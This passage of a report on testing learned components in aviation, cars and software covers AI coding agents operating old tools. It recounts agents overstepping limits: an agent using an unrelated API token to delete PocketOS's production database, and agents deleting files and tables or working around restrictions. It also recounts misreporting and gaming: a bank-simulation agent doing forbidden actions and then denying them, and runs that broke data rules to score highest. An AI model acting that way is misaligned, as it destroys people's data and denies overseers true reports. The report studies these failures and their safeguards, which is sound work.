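The standard, which the committee had scheduled for mid-2026, has already been delayed. EASA had worried that it would come too late to support the new rules. Two companion documents, one with supporting information and one on use cases, are targeted for June 2027. Until then, EASA can approve a learned component through special conditions, which it writes for a particular project and bases on its concept papers.

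EASA (2026) said the new material in proposed Issue 03, the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap, opens the way to operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Such operations would change what integration tests have to show, because many existing cockpit functions depend on a pilot to notice when something is wrong.

### The first approvals

Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* reported that EASA expected its first approvals to be for a runway-overrun warning system and then for traffic detection. The runway system seems to have come first. In December 2025 Brazil's civil aviation regulator, ANAC, announced a special condition for neural networks in the aircraft maker Embraer's system, which warns pilots if they may not be able to stop on the runway. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) reported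 European approval in July.

The system ANAC describes is very likely the one covered in Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026), since the maker, the function and the order of approvals all match. However, ANAC did not name the aircraft model, and the article describes the system's calculations without mentioning AI. ANAC says the networks are "frozen", so they do not learn in service, and that the system only issues warnings and has no control over the aircraft. It is not public whether EASA added its own conditions.

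Certification of the traffic detector has been slower. Daedalean planned to have it certified in 2023 and to follow it in 2024 with a system that could land an aircraft in an emergency. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, later spoke of early 2026, with continuous safety assessment once the system was in service, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. In December 2025 the drone maker Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs and said that civil work would continue alongside new defence projects (ASDNews, 2025). Neither EASA nor the company appears to have announced an approval by early December 2026, so there are no published conditions to examine.

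The runway system and the Collins function that suggests cruising altitudes are probably much easier to test than the detector. Collins used a small network to replace a calculation that needed more computing power, and Embraer chose its networks because they are fast and need little memory. In such cases, engineers can work out the right answer without the network. The runway system takes into account the aircraft's speed, weight, flap setting and braking ability, and the state of the runway. If engineers tried 20 values of each, there would be 3.2 million combinations (20⁵), and they could check the network's answer against a slower calculation for every one.

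The traffic detector's network takes image tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. Even if each pixel were only black or white, there would be 2²⁶²¹⁴⁴ possible tiles, and no formula gives the right answer for any of them. The approval of a runway-overrun system is therefore good evidence that regulators can handle a learned component with a few numerical inputs, but little evidence that they can handle one that takes camera images.

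### How carmakers divide the work

Carmakers also test from the part up to the vehicle. ISO 26262, their main safety standard for electronics and software, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Engineers first integrate hardware with software, then assemble the system, then install it in the vehicle, testing at each stage. They also inject faults, for example by cutting a sensor's signal while the car is braking, to see whether the other parts respond as designed. When they modify an existing system, the standard requires them to analyse what the change affects.

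A learned detector can cause an accident without malfunctioning. Low sun might hide a pedestrian from a working camera, and the network might process the image just as it did in the laboratory. Such hazards fall under ISO 21448 (2022), which covers the safety of the intended functionality and sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers can put known hazardous scenarios into a test plan, but they have to search for unknown ones, by driving in varied conditions or generating random variations in a simulator, and then argue that the remaining risk is low enough.

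ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. It covers an AI system's safety requirements, data, testing, and monitoring in use. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document that ISO can issue sooner than a full standard and revise later.

In practice, teams use three main kinds of test, which differ in how much of the host system is real.

| Test | What is real | What it can miss |
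|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The software | Real delays, sensor noise and the behaviour of worn brakes |
| Hardware in the loop | The software and the car's own computer, connected to a simulated car | Heat, vibration, power dips and the driver |
| Track | The whole car, with dummies for pedestrians | Anything that nobody thought to stage |

A team might run 10,000 scenarios overnight in simulation but only 30 in a day on a track. Engineers can therefore run the fewest tests on the setup that includes the most of the old system. This matters more for finding effects on that system than for measuring the detector's accuracy, because a simulated brake or display behaves only as its programmer specified.

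### SMIRK

Carmakers seldom publish their test plans, so outsiders can rarely check this reasoning on a real product. They can check it on SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking system whose developers applied AMLAS. Markus Borg and colleagues built SMIRK for research and released the software, its requirements and its safety case.

SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead, and when one is less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second learned model then checks whether the image resembles the training data. If it doesn't, SMIRK rejects the detection so that an unfamiliar object doesn't make the car brake unnecessarily. Its operating domain is deliberately limited to a straight rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and the car travelling at no more than 70 km/h.

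The safety case requires that, within 80 metres, the network identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy, place them within 50 centimetres of their true position, and give a false detection in no more than 0.1% of images. Within 50 metres, it may miss a pedestrian in no more than 7% of images. It must process ten images a second. The 80-metre range follows from the radar's four-second threshold, since a car at 70 km/h covers about 78 metres in that time.

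Another requirement is that in 99% of all runs of five consecutive images, the network misses a pedestrian in at most one. This is stricter than the limit on single images. If misses were independent and occurred in 7% of images, two or more of the five would fail in about 4% of runs, four times as many as allowed. To satisfy both limits, the miss rate would have to fall to about 3.3%. Real misses tend to cluster, because a pedestrian against a dark hedge is still against it a tenth of a second later, and this makes long gaps in detection more likely. The requirement suits integration because the braking decision depends on several images in a row.

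Borg and colleagues used a commercial driving simulator to generate images of adults and children. They examined the results overall and separately for groups such as children and running pedestrians. They then ran the complete braking system, SMIRK, in the same simulator, with pedestrians on a collision course and with simple shapes that it should ignore. They judged the evidence sufficient for a safety case within SMIRK's small domain.

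This demonstration tests the learned component thoroughly but barely tests the host. It included no real brakes and no driver who might come to rely on the system. The network was also trained and tested in the same simulator, so a quirk of the simulator's graphics could have helped it both times. In 2021, Borg and colleagues had run identical scenarios for another pedestrian detector in two commercial simulators and found notable differences, including in which scenarios revealed safety violations. They recommended using more than one simulator.

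### Retesting after an update

A carmaker can send new software to a whole fleet overnight, so it needs to know which tests to repeat. In Europe and other places that apply UN Regulation No. 156, the manufacturer must have an approved process for updates. Before releasing an update, it must assess whether the change affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval and, if so, go back to the approval authority. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no regulator approves an update beforehand.

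Tesla had a failure of this kind in October 2021, when it sent a new version of its driver-assistance software to cars in a test programme. According to its recall report, a car that had woken from one of two standby modes could lose communication between two chips in its computer. The neural networks that processed video then ran less consistently and sometimes produced false speeds for nearby vehicles, so cars sounded collision warnings or braked without cause. The recall covered 11,704 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes. It fixed the fault with another update within days.

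The braking function that misbehaved was older than the update, and the fault reached it through the network's output. An engineer tracing that output would have found the link easily, but the fault arose when the car woke from standby, which has no obvious place on a list of road situations to test. On a test bench where every run begins with a freshly started computer, the networks would have worked properly each time, however many traffic scenarios the engineers tried.

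Aircraft developers release updates more slowly. Bas Gouverneur of Daedalean told Scerri that the company was not yet using data from customers' flights to improve its detector. The slower pace gives engineers more time to repeat the integration tests, but without data from customers' flights they learn about fewer of the conditions missing from their list, and learn about them later.

### Aurora's trucks

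Aurora Innovation began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston around 1 May 2025, in trucks with nobody in the driver's seat. The company had added its sensors and computer to trucks made by Paccar. About two weeks later, Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, wrote that Paccar had asked Aurora to put a person in the driver's seat because of certain prototype parts in the base vehicle.

Aurora disagreed that having an observer in the front was necessary for safety. Urmson pointed to the nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests behind its safety case. But Aurora accepted the request and moved an observer, who had already been riding in the back on some trips, to the front. The observer was not there to drive, and the automated system remained responsible for everything, including pulling over after a fault.

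The immature parts belonged to the truck, but most of the testing concerned the automated driver. The companies did not say which parts were prototypes, but they may well have been backup steering and braking equipment. A driverless truck needs this equipment because no person can compensate for a failure, and ordinary trucks don't have all of it. If so, a truck that was mature with a human driver became partly a prototype when the driver was removed. NASA's lowest-element rule would have given the whole vehicle the readiness level of the prototype parts, regardless of how many tests the automated driver had passed.

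Two companies with detailed knowledge of the same vehicle drew different conclusions from the evidence about it, and the one that built the older part was more cautious. The episode doesn't show that Aurora's tests were wrong. Neither company said that a failure of the parts led to the request, and an observer who wouldn't operate the truck may have removed little risk.

Aurora continued with the observers on board. It added night driving in the summer and had covered 100,000 miles without a human driving by October 2025. It then planned to remove the observers by switching to a fleet of trucks from another manufacturer, International, due to start in 2026.

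### What a passed test leaves open

Tests can show a lot about a known interface. Engineers can measure how long a message takes, whether the units agree, and what the old part does when the message is late, missing or wrong. If an interface carries only a few numbers, they can try most of the values that matter. For some links, such as a one-way connection out of the old collision-avoidance equipment, an inspection can replace the test, and its result holds in every scenario, including those the test plan doesn't list.

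Integration tests can also establish how the system behaves in the scenarios on their list, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test them all. Suppose a scenario has ten features, such as the light, the road surface and the pedestrian's speed, each with four possible values. That gives 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. Test engineers often settle for covering every pair of values, which takes only about 30 well-chosen tests. But if a hazard needs three particular values at once, 30 tests have only slightly more than a one in three chance of including them, and for four values the chance is about one in nine.

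This calculation assumes that the ten features are the only ones that matter. Tesla's standby mode would have been an eleventh, and no number of passed tests on the first ten can show that an eleventh has no effect.

Engineers can still estimate how often they will meet something new. The Good-Turing rule bases this estimate on the number of kinds of event that have occurred exactly once. If a team sorts 10,000 hours of driving by the main situation in each hour, and 40 kinds of situation appear only once, then about 40 in 10,000 further hours, or 0.4%, should bring a new kind. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, would meet about four new situations a day. Most would be harmless. The estimate depends on how finely the team divides situations, and it leaves out conditions that nobody records, such as how the car started up.

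Those who want to reassess the whole system can fairly cite these limits as a reason not to restore its old rating until it has worked in real use. But a full reassessment also consists of listed scenarios. It includes more old parts than a narrower test, so it would probably have found more hazards of the Tesla kind, but it can't prove their absence either.

Anyone who wants to reassess only the affected area must decide what to do when a test finds no effect. Engineers can use theory to predict the strain between test points around a new wing, but they have no such theory for a camera-based network. The FAA committee's rule that unresolved items count as affected is sensible here. Under that rule, a test that finds no effect should take an old part off the list of affected items only if there is also a reason why no effect could reach it.

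Containment makes the unlisted scenarios less important when the monitor checks something simple, such as the aircraft's distance from the pavement edge, because engineers can then concentrate their tests on a few inputs. Errors in Tesla's cars would have been harder to contain. The false speeds triggered emergency braking, which is itself a safeguard, so a monitor would have needed an independent measurement of the other vehicles to detect that the braking was wrong.

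In a safety case, the claim that the scenario list is complete needs its own evidence, and later events can disprove it. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. For the light aircraft, the owner's reports of false tracks after the cowling was repainted would be evidence that the list was incomplete, as would a pilot's complaint about seeing two symbols for one glider. The developer would then add both cases to the tests for the next version.

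## Whether a stable tool stays ready when an AI agent uses it

Aircraft makers and carmakers put a learned component inside the host system, while many software companies let a language model operate the host from outside. Models now run database commands, type into a shell (the text interface to an operating system) and call the interfaces customers use to manage rented cloud servers. The old software keeps its code and settings, so there are no altered parts to list.

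### Agent scaffolds and old tools

A language model only produces text. To act, it needs an agent scaffold, the software around it that gives it tools, instructions, memory and permissions. Many researchers call this scaffold a harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness as the procedures that determine what the model sees, how its actions take effect and when the task ends.

A coding agent works in a loop. The scaffold sends the model the user's request, a list of tools and the results so far, and the model returns text that specifies a tool and how to use it. The scaffold runs that call, adds the result to the history and sends everything back. The loop repeats until the model stops or reaches a limit. Some scaffolds ask the user before they run a risky call, but users can often turn this off.

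Here the host system is the tool that the agent calls. Suppose a database has run for 20 years without losing a record. Its callers were mostly people, who usually had some idea of what depended on the data, and tested scripts, which made the same few calls every night. An agent composes each call as it goes, so it can use functions and combinations that the database's 20-year history barely covers. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) argues that developers should redesign software for machine callers because they have designed it mainly for people.

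### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. It kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers relied on. The founder, Jer Crane, described the events the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, before anyone knew whether the data would be recovered.

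1. The agent, the Cursor coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment.
2. It met a credential mismatch that blocked the task.
3. It looked for an API token, a stored key that authorises calls to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It used the token to send Railway one request, called volumeDelete, to delete a storage volume. Railway's system ran the request without asking for confirmation.
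5. The volume held the production data, and the backups on the same volume went with it. The deletion took nine seconds.

More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had meanwhile restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the database, and 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that both companies confirmed the restoration.

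Railway gave its own account in a company blog post (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The two accounts agree on the call but differ on the token and the backups.

| Point | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The call | One authenticated volumeDelete request, with no confirmation | The same |
| The agent's task | A routine job in staging | Fixing something unrelated to the deleted data |
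| The token | Every token had full authority, and nothing warned PocketOS of this | Narrower tokens existed, but the way to choose one was not obvious |
| The backups | Deleted with the volume | Made to look unavailable; Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters |
| Nine seconds, 30 hours, lost bookings | Reported | Not addressed |

The disagreement about tokens is smaller than it looks, because most of Railway's narrower tokens limit which projects a caller can reach, rather than which operations it can perform. A token limited to staging would presumably have prevented this deletion, but one limited to the production project might not have, and PocketOS may well have needed access to that project to manage its domains.

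Crane also published the explanation the agent gave when asked. According to that reply, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of a past action whether or not the explanation is accurate. The reply also quoted a standing instruction not to run destructive commands unless the user requested them. As quoted, the instruction covered version-control commands and didn't mention storage volumes. It was only text for the model to read, and nothing in the scaffold or at Railway enforced it.

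### What Railway changed

Railway's customers already had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through its web dashboard, but a deletion through the API, the interface for programs, was immediate and permanent. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, reports that Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API so that "a runaway script or an overeager agent" could no longer destroy data with one request. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to show people more clearly what a token allows when they create it. Tom's Hardware reported that PocketOS and Railway were both working to improve Railway's tools.

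By early December 2026, Railway had gone further by blocking AI agents from running the command that deletes a single file from a volume, according to its documentation. A person has to run it instead. The documentation describes no such block for the command that deletes a whole volume, although that command has an option for a two-factor code. The PocketOS agent used neither command, since it sent its request directly to the API.

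### An old flaw or a new caller

One explanation is that Railway's tool had always been unsafe. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer with two conflicting volumes used the same API call to delete the wrong one, which held production data. The customer did not mention an AI agent in the post (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent, as documented, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Crane calls the broad tokens "a 2015-era oversight" and objects that the backups shared a volume with the data, which also supports this explanation.

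Some users blamed PocketOS. One wrote in a Railway forum thread that customers should be fine if they don't leave a production key in a random file (sungkhum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*).

The other explanation is that the tool was adequate for its old callers and became unready when agents began using it. Abdelwahab writes that the API carried out the agent's request just as it would one from an automated deployment, and that agents are stretching "the assumptions the API was built on". A script written to add and remove domains could have used the PocketOS token indefinitely without deleting a volume, because the script contained no call to do so. The token's excess authority would have caused no harm, and nobody could have detected it from the token's clean record.

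The deletion flaw was old, as antjanlaban's loss shows. But fixed scripts don't search a disk for keys and then use one for a purpose its owner never intended, so "any script could have done it" is too strong. The reasoning behind NASA's heritage rule and the changed product rule would support reassessing the tool, because its callers are a large part of its environment and of the assumptions behind its design.

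More use can also make an old flaw matter more, even if agents are no more careless than people. Suppose 10,000 customers each delete one volume a year through the API, and one deletion in 1,000 removes the wrong volume. That is ten wrong deletions a year, few enough for a company to treat each as a customer's mistake. If agents make deletions ten times as common and the error rate stays the same, there are 100 wrong deletions a year.

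Railway's two changes fit different explanations. The 48-hour delay protects against careless people as well as agents, so it fixes the old flaw. By blocking agents from running the command, Railway treats the same function as ready for people but not for agents.

### Twenty calls in a row

Most tasks take many calls, so small error rates compound. If each call succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* calls succeed with probability *p*ⁿ.

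| Success rate per call | All of 20 calls | All of 100 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 98% | 67% | 13% |

If a tool works 99.9% of the time, 98% of 20-call runs will have no tool faults. An agent that picks the right call 98% of the time will pick correctly all 20 times in only 67% of runs. About 65% of runs will have neither kind of error. Making the tool perfect would raise that figure by little more than one percentage point, while raising the agent's accuracy from 98% to 99% would raise it by about 15.

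A tool's success rate also differs from the agent's because it measures only whether the tool executes requests properly. When the agent asked Railway to delete the volume, Railway's software did so promptly and correctly, so an engineer using this measure would have recorded a success.

Independence is a rough assumption. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early result on τ-bench, a simulated customer service desk, where the model GPT-4o solved 61% of tasks on a single attempt and 25% on all eight of eight attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 2%. The model evidently solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely, so an average success rate describes neither group well. Success rates probably vary in the same way among single calls.

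Agents can also notice and repair many of their mistakes. After searching for the wrong file, an agent can search again, so a real agent may finish far more than 67% of such tasks. The multiplication applies best to calls that nobody can undo. If three of the 20 calls are irreversible, an agent with a 98% success rate per call gets all three right about 94% of the time, and retrying can't fix the other 6%.

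### Changing the scaffold or the model

Both the model and the scaffold affect how often an agent picks the right tool call. Researchers can measure the effect of each by changing it and holding the other fixed.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), an early and influential study, gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 real bug reports from Python projects and counted a bug as fixed if the project's tests then passed. The model fixed 11.0% of the bugs with a plain Linux shell and 18.0% with an interface designed for language models. The new interface showed at most 100 lines of a file at a time, let the model replace a block of lines with one command, and rejected edits that contained certain errors. Claude 3 Opus fixed 13.0% with the new interface, so changing the interface mattered about as much as changing the model on these tasks.

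Both models are long obsolete, but one failure is still instructive because the tool itself worked properly. Yang and colleagues tried a search tool like those in editors for people, which shows one match at a time. The agent succeeded less often with this tool (12.0%) than with no special search tool (15.7%). The tool was designed for a user who would skim, but the agent tended to step through every match until it ran out of budget or memory.

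Later comparisons also found that changing the scaffold can have large effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on *SWE-bench Pro*, a harder set of coding tasks, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long workflows in several languages, found that Claude Opus 4.8 ranged from 69.8% to 92.3% across four scaffolds, while GLM-5.1 varied by less than one point. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports the reverse experiment, in which the scaffold stayed the same and the model changed. The score with mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold, rose from 52.8% to 76.8% when Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

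Many such comparisons run each combination only once, so part of the difference may be luck. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured this by also rerunning agents with nothing changed, using seven models and three scaffolds. On 45 hard coding tasks, a plain rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. They cite a similar result from another benchmark, *Agents' Last Exam*, where scores differed by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with one model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models with one scaffold.

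Liu and Han did find real scaffold effects in particular combinations of model and scaffold. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, the OpenCode scaffold scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, probably because it doesn't prompt a model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. Of the 34 attempts that ended that way, 33 failed. With a different model, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of the other scaffolds on the hard tasks. A team that chose its scaffold from tests on one model could easily choose the wrong one for its next model.

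Scaffolds can also interfere with old software independently of the model's judgement. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), two scaffolds supplied a copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, that differed from the one used for grading. In 13 trials the agent rebuilt a module with its copy and the grader then crashed. This is a small-scale interaction hazard, because each copy of Node worked on its own.

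### Actions outside the task

An agent can fix a bug but delete something important along the way, and a success score would not show the deletion. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of runs in which an agent took at least one action outside the task, with permission checks disabled. In one of its 500 scenarios, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains obvious rubbish and the only copy of some production passwords, in a file whose name makes it look old.

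| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |

The scaffold mattered more here than it did for Liu and Han's success rates. Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the scaffold. OpenHands, which had the lowest rates, stops to ask whether to continue. It also completed slightly more of the tasks than the others did, so its low rates don't come from doing less work. The exact rates are less certain, because a person rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those the automatic rules had flagged were harmless. All of these harmless runs were in one type of scenario.

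Telling an agent what it is allowed to touch also seems to help keep it in bounds, but by an amount that is hard to predict. In a smaller set of paired tests with Claude Code and GLM-4.6, no run went out of bounds when the request stated these limits, but 17.1% did when Qu and colleagues removed that statement. The effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points when they also varied other features of the scenarios.

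Averages can hide this kind of variation. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the overall variation in safety scores, but it changed one model's score on one test by 47.5 points.

### The same agent twice

Flight software should always respond the same way to the same conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how far AI agents meet that standard. They ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, turning off the models' adjustable randomness where possible. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds on all five attempts, or on none, scores 1. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

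Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models. Accuracy rose a great deal over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and many models did worse when an instruction was reworded. However, recent models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their results better. These tests don't cover the more capable models that have appeared since.

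Agents tended to use similar kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. Order matters a great deal when using an old tool. An agent that deletes a volume before trying to copy it makes the same two calls as one that copies it first, but it loses the data.

Other measurements show that a fair test needs more than a few runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) analyzed 60,000 runs on a standard coding benchmark and found that a single-run score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was chosen. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) tested six combinations of agent and model, running each 52 times on the same task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. Results varied more between identical runs than between the averages of the six combinations. Comparing two combinations on three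 runs each would have put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

Ten of those 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven with the highest scores. A company that picked the best result without checking how the agent got it would have picked one that broke the rules.

### Retesting the whole workflow

People who favor reassessing a whole system after any change would test the model, scaffold and tool together before relying on them. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) supports this with an experiment in a simulated bank. Four models each ran in five scaffolds on 156 customer requests, such as withdrawing from a loan or refunding a fee. The bank's software carried out every action it received, even forbidden ones. One model handled 93.6% of cases correctly in its best scaffold and 82.1% in its worst, where it could read the bank's rules only by searching for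 them. The scaffold made no detectable difference for another model. Huyut concludes that a bank should validate each pair of model and scaffold, although the statistical test for whether the scaffold's effect differs between models fell just short of the usual threshold.

Testers also have to check the log of the agent's actions. In 26% of the violations, the agent carried out a forbidden action, which the bank's log recorded, and then told the customer that it hadn't. Anyone reading only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal.

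Retesting is difficult because the parts change so often. Liu and Han cite research that found popular scaffolds have more than two releases a day, and they estimate that reliably detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 445 tasks. A company could freeze its scaffold, much as EASA requires a frozen model. But Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that the provider of a hosted model can change the software behind it at any time, so the customer may not know that a retest is due.

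### Retesting only the permissions

A narrower approach is to check only what the agent can newly reach. The engineer has to start from every credential on the machine, because the tools listed in the scaffold may be only a small part of what the agent can reach. A list of the tools that PocketOS meant its agent to use would have omitted the domain token. A search of the disk for stored keys should have found it, and using it to delete an empty test volume would have shown its real authority. These checks don't require running the model, and a new model doesn't invalidate them.

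*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team that would have benefited from such a check. Three developers had turned off approvals because the prompts interrupted their work, and their machines held credentials that could reach production databases. Two of their agents deleted tables in production. Both tables were temporary ones the developers meant to rebuild, so no harm was done and the company didn't treat the deletions as incidents, but the same permissions would have let an agent delete a table that mattered.

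Permissions can't ensure that an agent uses its legitimate authority well. In Huyut's bank, the agent needed permission to process loan withdrawals to do its job, but the most common failure was processing one that the rules didn't allow, often because the model miscounted the days since the customer signed.

### Limiting what a call can do

Like run-time assurance, Railway's 48-hour delay keeps the system recoverable whatever the learned component does. It works for every model and scaffold, and Railway only has to test it once. But it depends on someone noticing the deletion in time. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but a company might not miss a rarely used archive for a month.

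Delays work better for deletions than for many other actions. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong address, the harm is done as soon as the message arrives. For such actions the operator has to refuse the call or ask a person first, but frequent approval requests lead people to turn them off, as the three developers did.

A second model can do some of the checking. When Huyut added a reviewer that approved or blocked each action, violations fell from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases and the agent didn't wrongly refuse more requests. But the reviewer was another copy of the same model, and it didn't help with the 14-day limit on loan withdrawals, probably because it made the same mistakes with dates, which a few lines of ordinary code could have avoided.

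Crane argues that the limits belong in the tool, where the agent can't ignore them. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. A partial limit is much less useful against an agent that can look for another route, so Railway's restriction on one file command protects little if the agent can delete the file some other way.

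### Relying on a record of use

There is still little evidence of how agents perform in operation. Reports of similar accidents have continued since April. In July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) described how Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. These reports show that the problem extends beyond one company's API, but nobody has published how many agents worked without incident over the same months. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that strong test results don't establish a rate of incidents in production either, and that a lack of figures is no reason to leave a production system exposed.

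A company can build its own record, but the record has to be long. By the 3/*p* rule, showing that fewer than one call in 100,000 is destructive and unwanted takes about 300,000 calls without such a call. At 2,000 calls a day, that would take five months, and by then the company will probably have changed the model or the scaffold, which restarts the count.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to production, and require higher scores when no person reviews its work. An agent could begin with read-only access, for example, and then make changes that are easy to undo. Delaying deletions also helps, because the operator can count and reverse the unwanted ones. If customers cancelled 30 of the 10,000 deletions that agents requested in a month, Railway could estimate the error rate at about 0.3% without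 any customer losing a database.
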